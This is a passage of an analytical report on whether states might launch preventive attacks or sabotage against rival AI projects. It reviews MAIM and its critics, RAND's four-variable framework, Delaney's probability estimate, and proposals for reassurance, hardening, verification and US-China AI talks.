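Unlike players in the bargaining games, a government watching a rival train an advanced AI would not know when power would shift or by how much. It would have to decide whether to attack a data center because of weapons the AI might help design years later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make such an attack less likely, notes that writers on the subject "vary dramatically" in how likely they think preventive conflict is. These writers have no past AI races to learn from, so their reasons are more useful than their probability estimates.

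### The case for expecting sabotage

The best-known argument that governments would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of Scale AI. In its scenario, a state is close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and the AI itself could threaten everyone if it doesn't, so rivals have reason to stop the project either way. A believable promise not to dominate them would remove only the first danger, so the problem goes beyond the commitment problem in Fearon's model.

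A worried rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks. It could bomb data centers as a later resort, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. They argue that no state could protect a large AI project against all these methods. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in.

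Any state that seeks AI dominance must therefore expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They expect it to produce a standoff that delays superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. To maintain the standoff, each side would have to know how far the other was prepared to go and be able to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

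Debs and Monteiro found similarly that when everyone can see a build-up, the threat of attack keeps the peace without being carried out. In their model, this happens only if the potential attacker has a good chance of detecting the project and would lose less by fighting than by giving in. Critics of MAIM doubt that either condition holds.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are also weaker than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposals about the Soviet Union and American planning against China's nuclear program. People seriously considered preventive attack in both cases, but neither led to one. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, is a better precedent for the milder forms of sabotage, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

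### Triggers, effects and escalation

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early reply, and Mazarr restates its main objections in his later essay. One is that a rival's progress offers no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves in many small steps. Intelligence about those steps is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Each side would study the other's work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread it.

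Oscar Delaney of the research institute IAPS has surveyed the debate, drawing on several critics and on a response to them by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One answer in the survey is that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. China could also make its limits clear by starting with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate.

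The comparison with Russian jets probably makes deterrence look too easy. Russia can easily keep its aircraft well away from NATO airspace, but an American AI company would have to give up much of its business to stay well below a dangerous level of AI, and it may not know where that level is.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney's survey includes the reply that computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to damage. The disagreement is partly about the aim of an attack. An attacker might need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but only a few to delay one company's most advanced project. But the United States has several leading AI companies, so the others could carry on if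 one were delayed.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the victim of a cyberattack or sabotage may not know whom to punish. This makes such attacks safer to carry out but poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI often produces unpredictable results, which would help to hide sabotage. A company that mistook the damage for an ordinary fault would try again. Once it knew that rivals were sabotaging AI projects, it might instead blame China for an ordinary fault.

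Mazarr's most serious objection is the risk of escalation. During the Cold War, each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to keep threatening to attack first. MAIM would make that threat permanent, and he and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Delaney lists reasons to expect a calmer outcome. American voters probably care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and Washington might agree to slow its AI development if Beijing limited its own. However, American leaders might see giving in to sabotage as weakness, or think China was bluffing.

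Peter Wildeford and Delaney also criticized MAIM in their April 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more constructive and looks for the changes MAIM would need in order to deter.

Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, a rival's last chance to strike comes before the AI is finished. But if the new AI needed years to produce working interceptors and sensors, the rival could wait and raid the factories and launch sites instead, as B could in the running example. Much of the argument for attacking data centers therefore depends on how soon a finished AI could protect the country that built it.

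### RAND's four variables

Burdette and Demelash examined preventive attack more broadly, using three scenarios in which it might occur. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*): the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

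An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first country to develop it will stay ahead. Powell's model likewise found preventive war attractive when the shift in power was large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

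How well an attack would work depends partly on how companies build AGI. If they need a few enormous data centers, an attacker has a short list of critical targets, but an attack would achieve less if they can spread the work across many protected sites. The attacker also has to consider that a rival that still has its researchers and a copy of its best model can start again from there.

The main risk of attacking a nuclear power is a general war. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might take that risk if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a war that destroyed them anyway. A government would need to believe both, since one that was sure of future subjugation but expected any attack to lead to nuclear war would have little reason to strike.

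The last variable is political: how leaders expect the rival to behave once it is stronger. Leaders who think they will eventually have to fight it or submit to unreasonable demands may prefer to fight sooner, as Moltke did with Russia in 1914. A government that expects to be left alone can tolerate a large shift in power.

The framework includes no method for weighing the variables against each other. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a judgment about scenarios rather than a calculation. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for attacks in general rather than for wars.

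Applying the four variables to both sides suggests why the leader might be the likelier attacker.

| Variable | State behind, before its rival has AGI | State ahead, once it alone has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | A forecast about a technology that nobody has seen working | The loss of an advantage it already has and understands |
| Effect of an attack | Probably a delay to a stronger rival's program | Probably a longer delay, because the target is less advanced and AGI could help plan the attack |
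| Cost of an attack | Retaliation by a rival that is at least as strong | Lower if AGI has improved its defenses, but still very high against a nuclear power |
| Inevitability of conflict | Depends on how it expects the leader to behave | Depends on how it expects the follower to behave |

The historical record supports the right-hand column only in part. Israel and the United States were far ahead of Iraq, Syria and Iran when they attacked, but none of the three had nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is the closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI, and the United States let it end without attacking.

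Clark concludes from the framework that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become are more likely to consider attacking, so efforts to inform them could raise the risk of war. Keeping them uninformed would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

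### Delaney's estimate

Most of these specialists avoid giving probabilities, but Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Chinese Communist Party would fall from power or that China would no longer be a great power. He then gives a 60 percent chance that China will act to prevent this. The strategic logic seems strong to him, but he thinks any government would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin acting. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent.

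That figure covers Chinese actions ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions, not just a missile attack on an American data center. Delaney thinks the more extreme actions are much less likely. He counts China as having acted only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. A missile strike that delayed one company by three months would therefore not count, though a long series of cyberattacks could. The estimate excludes every country except China, although Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI.

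The same numbers give the chances of three other outcomes. There is a 30 percent chance that China doesn't expect to be disempowered, and a 28 percent chance that it does expect this but fails to cause a six-month delay. There is a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. This last outcome could mean a war, or only that American companies continue their work in better-protected places.

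Delaney's 25 percent may be too low as an estimate of how likely the threat of Chinese sabotage is to slow American AI, because his second step requires China to attack. If the United States were so sure of sabotage that it never tried to build superintelligence alone, MAIM would have worked, but the second step would fail. Delaney recognizes that Washington might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to give in later.

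Delaney also describes the three steps as largely independent. Multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence, provided that each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 60 percent chance that the United States backs down must therefore apply to the cases in which China attacks, and those cases may be unusual. Delaney says that China may be less likely to act if it expects a strong American response.

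The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In every row, China expects disempowerment 70 percent of the time. In those cases, China causes a serious delay 60 percent of the time, and the United States is the kind of opponent that would back down 60 percent of the time. The rows differ only in how closely China's success in causing a delay is correlated with the United States being that kind of opponent.

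| Connection between the two sides' choices | China acts if the US would back down | China acts if the US would not | Overall chance that China acts and the US backs down | Overall chance that China acts and the US does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| China can partly tell how determined the US is | 80% | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| The same events frighten China and make the US more determined | 40% | 90% | 17% | 25% |

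The second row is less worrying than the third, because China mostly attacks when it can expect to succeed. The situation in the third row could follow from an American breakthrough that convinced Beijing it was about to lose and Washington it was about to win. Both governments would then be least willing to compromise, and a dangerous outcome would be more likely than a successful threat.

The answer is also sensitive to modest errors in the three estimates. It falls from 25 percent to 15 if each estimate is 10 percentage points too high, and rises to 39 if each is 10 points too low. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle them to within 10 points, though they are consistent with his earlier view that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

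### Short decision times

Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries most about speed. He predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless governments or companies make a major effort to prevent it. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up diplomatic and military contacts. Brundage thinks the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months, as it regularly does among private companies. A state that believed its rival would soon neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but in this report's terms it would be preventive.

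He also describes a "flash war," in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting before it does great harm. A limited act of sabotage could become much more dangerous if the victim's defenses responded this way, and hotlines might be too slow to help.

Brundage also thinks AI companies are far from being able to stop sophisticated government hackers from stealing their models. Even if the United States stays ahead, other countries should be close behind, limited mainly by their computing power for running stolen models. A state that could steal the leading model would have much less reason to risk a war over it. Better security could remove this alternative and strengthen the state's motive to attack.

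In the same collection, Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. A short race leaves less time for misjudgments to build up, but also less time to correct them. Her argument depends on openness, but companies or governments that think they are about to win may be the least willing to share what they know.

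### When racing invites attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who accept the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence should expect the race to be very dangerous. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might prefer a limited attack on it, with some risk of nuclear war, to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that the assumptions are true.

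They consider three ways in which the United States might race without a large risk of war. Its rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the project's use of energy, equipment and researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which would require a race so close that the United States could spare no time for safety.

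A rival might also think it didn't need to win the race. Delaney suggests that China could count on copying or stealing American advances quickly enough to keep the United States from gaining a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman would answer that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if military power jumps suddenly, and that a follower couldn't catch up after such a jump. A government that expected gradual progress would be much less worried.

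Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, like the coordination game that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found when the shared harm from acceleration was high. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. A state then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. A state confident of controlling its AI and avoiding war might value racing alone at 9, and it would then do better to hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about cooperation therefore depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race would probably suffer.

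Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war are weakest in the case of an obvious intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Until then, a rival's AI work may look too harmless to justify war with a nuclear power. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and the available tests are often inaccurate, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. An obvious acceleration could remove much of this uncertainty and convince skeptical leaders that the danger was real and close.

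Such an acceleration might not be obvious from outside, because it would begin with a company's unreleased models. Foreign governments would have to rely on spies, public statements and indirect signs. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages are arguably already visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents play in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

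A government that accepted Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 might think it had about a year to act, even though a disarming system would take longer to build. Rendall and colleagues also stress how hard it is to predict what superintelligence would mean for international relations.

A crisis over Taiwan could lower the barrier to attack. Taiwan supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney argues that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting.

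### Who expects to lose

Analysts outside China expect it to be behind in computing power, but perhaps not far behind in AI models. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to develop superintelligence, though China may also be able to compete. Delaney says China has less computing power than the United States, which might push its developers toward AI designs that need less of it.

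The gap between American and Chinese models could stay small if Brundage is right that American companies can't yet protect their models from government hackers. A six-month delay, the minimum in Delaney's estimate, might then let China catch up in models but would do little to ease its shortage of computing power.

Chinese leaders could draw different conclusions from these two gaps. If they look mainly at models, they may think that China can follow closely and has no need to attack. China's shortage of computing power is more worrying if AI starts to do most AI research, because the country with more computing power could then run many more artificial researchers. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models.

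Western analysts report little sign that Chinese leaders expect a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, most reports on official perceptions agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and expect open models to help China gain influence abroad. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

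Chinese leaders might also fear that an American company will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fear would be enough to justify sabotage. But it could instead lead Beijing to seek an agreement, because a war would not make AI safer. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

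Katzke and Futerman cite Chinese strategists who favor "asymmetric strategic stability," in which China and a stronger power remain vulnerable to each other. Their position suggests Beijing would see a working disarming system as a grave threat, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders expect AI to produce one.

Several steps in the case for a Chinese attack are therefore assumptions by analysts outside China. Delaney assumes that China will follow American progress closely and distrust any American promise of restraint. Because most countries give sovereignty the highest priority, he infers that China would take great risks to protect its own. These are reasonable assumptions about a capable government, but they describe what China should do if it saw the situation as he does. His 70 percent forecast also depends on Chinese awareness growing in the coming years, so it doesn't conflict with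 reports that Chinese experts are fairly relaxed now.

American beliefs are easier to observe. Mazarr says US officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that he insists the United States is leading China and everyone else. Taken at face value, his remarks show that he believes the first mover will gain a lasting advantage and expects the United States to win. Those beliefs fit the kind of state that Burdette and Demelash consider likelier to attack, one determined to keep a monopoly, though nothing in the remarks suggests that Trump is considering an attack on Chinese AI.

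Such public statements also give Beijing reasons to worry, whatever Chinese leaders currently think of the technology. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." In the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI.

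The present calm might not last. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly and gradually enough to discourage violence, but he accepts that if it crossed a single profound threshold, one or both sides could have to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. For years, a government that had dismissed superintelligence would have felt no pressure to attack and done little to protect its nuclear forces. It might then have only months to choose between an attack and a settlement.

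## Proposals to reduce the incentive to strike

A settlement would have to make waiting look better to B than attacking. In the models section's rough calculation, which used invented numbers, B attacked because the benefit of attacking, 48 (0.8 × 0.6 × 100), exceeded the loss from retaliation, 40 (0.4 × 100). The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for B to prefer waiting.

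| What changes | Now | B waits at | Proposals that aim at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A finishes and uses its advantage | 0.8 | About 0.67 or less | Signals of restraint, verification, limits on pace |
| Chance that a strike stops A | 0.6 | 0.5 or less | Dispersing and hardening AI sites |
| What B loses if A uses its advantage | 100 | About 83 or less | More survivable forces for B |
| Chance that A retaliates | 0.4 | 0.48 or more | Clearer threats by A |

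A fairly small change in any row is enough, so none of these proposals has to work perfectly. But several of them also move another number in the direction that favors striking.

### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways the United States could lower the first number. The United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it able to. The paper calls using AI to make such threats "trampling" and describes two obstacles to a believable commitment.

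The power-shift problem is that A has to reassure B about a future in which A is far stronger. A's good behavior today, while rivals can still hurt it, is weak evidence of how it would behave then. A penalty that looks large now could also be trivial to A if AI made it many times richer. The type-shift problem is that A's intentions can change. Voters may replace a cautious government, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

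In Patell and Guest's model, A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by trampling B, or aggressive, and would gain a lot. B can't tell which. Suppose an early war would cost A 100 and an aggressive A would gain 500 from trampling B. A could try to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, which it pays now whatever it does later. A restrained A would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 600, because peace also gives it the chance to trample B. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one, so paying it can't show B that A is restrained. Installment costs, which A pays later whatever it does (the upkeep of a foreign base, for example), fail for the same reason.

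With the other two kinds of signal, what A loses depends on how it behaves. A government ties its hands when it exposes itself to a penalty for breaking its word, for instance by promising in public to respect other countries' sovereignty. With a reducible cost, it pays money up front and recovers it if it keeps its word. Either signal can work in the model if the penalty is at least 500, because even an aggressive A would then hold back, and B wouldn't need to know whether A was aggressive.

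A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. A smaller penalty achieves nothing in the model, because B knows exactly how much an aggressive A would gain. In practice B would be unsure of the gain, so a moderate penalty could still let B rule out some of the governments it fears.

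Now suppose B is convinced that A's present government is restrained, but sees a chance p that it will turn aggressive before the AI is ready, with no penalty large enough to stop it. War now costs B an amount c, and being trampled later would cost it V_B. B waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B

If a preventive war were certain to stop A and would harm B a fifth as much as being trampled by A, B would tolerate at most a 20 percent chance that A will change and trample it. If the war had only a 50 percent chance of stopping A, B would gain less by fighting, and the limit would rise to 40 percent.

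### Why partial reassurance can be enough

Those limits apply if B is sure that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest expect real rivals to doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, and that the United States would use it to trample them. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that A would get it if so, which gives A a 30 percent chance of gaining the advantage. If war would be a fifth as bad for B as being trampled, and was sure to stop A, B waits as long as it thinks A is no more than 67 percent likely to abuse its power. The limit was 20 percent when B was sure A would gain the advantage.

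A's restraint doesn't have to last forever either. If B expects to recover, as it does by year 11 in the running example, it needs reassurance only until then.

Measures meant to reassure B can also alarm it. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, but they recognize that a rival could take new rules as a sign that such weapons were near. Suppose B puts the chance of abuse at 60 percent. The overall chance of being trampled is then 18 percent, and B waits. The new rules lower B's estimate of the chance of abuse to 50 percent, but B also concludes from them that a decisive advantage is 70 percent likely to be possible. The overall chance rises to 21 percent, just above the limit, and B attacks. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because new rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was coming.

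### Writing sovereignty into a model's specification

One of Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions is to change model specifications, the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave. Developers could add a rule that models respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Companies write the specifications, but rivals may not see much difference between an American company and its government. Patell and Guest cite a study in which Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

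The rule does little to solve the power-shift problem. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the expense would hardly discourage a government that expected to dominate the world. Even a model that followed the rule might help overpower a rival without anyone asking it to. It might refuse to plan an attack on Chinese submarines but agree to design a better magnetic sensor for geologists, which the navy could use to find the submarines.

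The rule works somewhat better against the type-shift problem. If changing the specification required a public procedure and regular audits, a new government would have to either reveal its intentions or break the rules in secret. Officials who disagreed would have grounds to object, and B might get some warning. But a warning would help B only if B still had time to respond, and B could respond by attacking.

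Patell and Guest also consider a much stronger version, a "foreclosure guarantee", which would leave A unable to trample B even if it wanted to. Every powerful American model would have to lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, and nobody knows how to ensure that. The guarantee would also have to last as each model helped to build the next, perhaps because each one refused to work on a successor without the same restrictions. But developers may need to correct an AI's goals, and restrictions that nobody could remove would make that harder. Someone could also use the same method to make bad restrictions permanent.

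### Deposits, locks and war powers

Other measures would bind the government directly. Congress could insist on more say before a president uses force, which would make breaking a promise more politically damaging. Whether the requirement covered a disarming strike would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which never became law, applied to combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but a disarming strike might be over in hours.

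A deposit, or escrow, would be a reducible cost. A could make one by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If A attacked B, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, so to keep them A would have to capture them at the same time as it attacked B. Because A could use the chips throughout, the host would never have to return them, so A couldn't wait to get its deposit back and then attack.

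A could also build active shields, weapons with locks that let them fire only after an enemy attacks. Locking only A's missile defenses would not reassure B, because interceptors already fire only at incoming missiles and are still part of what threatens B. The locks would therefore have to cover most of A's offensive arsenal. Each side would also try to fool the sensors that detect whether an attack has occurred. A simpler lock might disable a missile when it enters the rival's airspace.

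The most extreme idea is automatic degradation, in which A's own military data centers would lose power if sensors detected that A had struck first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. B would have a reason to fake evidence of a first strike by A, and a false alarm could cripple A just when it needed to defend itself. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

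### Resilience as an alternative to sabotage

A could instead make B's strike less likely to work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller don't offer this as a way to win or slow the race to AGI.

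Combining well-protected data centers with quick countermeasures suits a country that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind. If the United States is ahead, well-protected data centers give rivals less reason to attack. If it falls behind, quick countermeasures could preserve its ability to retaliate, which would give it less reason to attack its rivals.

Mazarr proposes a combination of resilience and promises that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like subjugation. The United States would also keep up in AI development, watch rivals' programs closely, and disperse, hide and harden its own. The proposal relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly. If B expected a sudden jump, it would find it very hard to keep a promise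 not to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, requires AI projects to remain vulnerable rather than hardened, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain them. The threat is also meant to restrain projects that might lose control of their AI, and hardening a project would not make that accident less likely. Mazarr would address this by preparing the whole society for accidents and misuse, for example with better cybersecurity and disaster recovery. That might limit the damage but wouldn't stop the project.

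Hardening can look like preparation for an attack. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the Rideout strategy, objects that Beijing might see hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly. That suspicion would be reasonable, since a country planning to disarm its rival would probably protect its own AI first.

Hardening also takes time, which can give B a reason to attack before it is finished. Suppose B puts the chance that A will finish and use its advantage at 0.7, and expects to learn within a year whether the true figure is 0.9 or 0.5. Attacking now has an expected benefit of 42 and an expected loss of 40 from retaliation, for a net gain of 2. Without hardening, B does better to wait, because it would attack next year only if the figure turned out to be 0.9, which gives it an even chance of a net gain of 14. But if A's hardening will cut the chance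 of a successful strike from 0.6 to 0.3 by then, attacking next year won't be worthwhile even at 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0, so B attacks now. Missile defenses that met Nitze's criteria would have created the same pressure to attack early. A would do better to protect its sites while B still thinks A is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage.

### More survivable forces for the state behind

A could also accept B's ability to retaliate, or even help preserve it, for example by limiting its own interceptors or no longer trying to track B's submarines. B's forces would need to survive an attack and, as Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, endure through a crisis.

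If B had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, it would lose less when A completed its capability, because A would find it much harder to dominate a country that could still destroy A's cities. This also largely avoids the type-shift problem, since B would depend on its own submarines and missile trucks and not on the intentions of A's next government. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

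The power-shift problem remains, because A can't promise that its AI will never find a way to track the submarines. B might also become bolder, because its weapons would protect it from full-scale retaliation if it raided A's project. Suppose more survivable forces cut B's loss from 100 to 80 but also cut the chance of retaliation from 0.4 to 0.3. Attacking is then worth about 38 against 30, and B still attacks. B might also fear economic pressure or AI-assisted political influence, and nuclear weapons are of little use against either.

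### Verification of AI projects

With inspections, B wouldn't have to rely only on A's word. According to Patell and Guest, B would need to confirm that the American AI systems it knows about can't or won't help to trample it, and that no others exist. Methods for checking the known systems are still immature, and A would want to keep its training techniques secret. Confirming that there are no others might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out hidden data centers.

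Even imperfect inspections could help. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has a secret project, and inspectors would have an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, B's estimate should fall to about 8 percent.

But inspectors learn where the data centers are, how they get their power and which ones matter most, and B could use this information to plan an attack. If inspections lowered the first number in the calculation from 0.8 to 0.6, but this knowledge raised the chance of a successful strike from 0.6 to 0.8, attacking would still be worth 48. Mazarr's plan contains a similar conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programs while hiding parts of its own, and if China did the same, neither would learn much.

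Inspectors might need less access if the chips themselves could enforce agreed limits on what an AI can do. Patell and Guest discuss one such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, but its designers say it might need several more years of development.

### Agreed limits on pace

Slower progress would make the shift in power more gradual, which would give B time to protect its forces and both sides time to bargain. In September 2026, Trump rejected slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by at least a year and suggested that China wanted to stop American progress.

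American companies could also agree among themselves to limit the capabilities of their models. That would reassure Beijing only if it could check that the companies were complying and believed that the US government didn't have more advanced models elsewhere. The companies would also need a measure of capability that was hard to game.

Limits on pace could backfire even if pace could be measured well. Companies might rush to finish their most advanced work before a limit took effect. B might see a limit that preserved A's lead indefinitely as permanent inferiority. An agreed limit would also create a clear threshold for attack, which critics say mutual assured AI malfunction lacks. If a company crossed it slightly, perhaps by accident, B might feel obliged to carry out a threat it would otherwise never have made.

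### Talks between Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. At the end of the Washington summit that week, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

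The incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either side would now assure the other that such a break-in wasn't deliberate. A working channel would lower the risk of a war that neither side wanted, but it wouldn't change what B expects to lose if A finishes first. A government that carried out covert sabotage could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

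Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

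Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding could reduce the danger of the "flash war" that Brundage fears if both sides kept to it, but it would not stop a person from ordering a disarming strike or an attack on an AI project.

The two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up a plan to strengthen strategic stability, according to Adevărul's *Cum se vede de la Beijing* (2026), a Romanian press review. They and President Putin pledged to reduce nuclear risks, but without a timetable or a way to verify the pledges. The plan could eventually address B's fears more directly than the AI talks do, if it protected each side's ability to retaliate.

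The United States and China are still competing while they talk. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).
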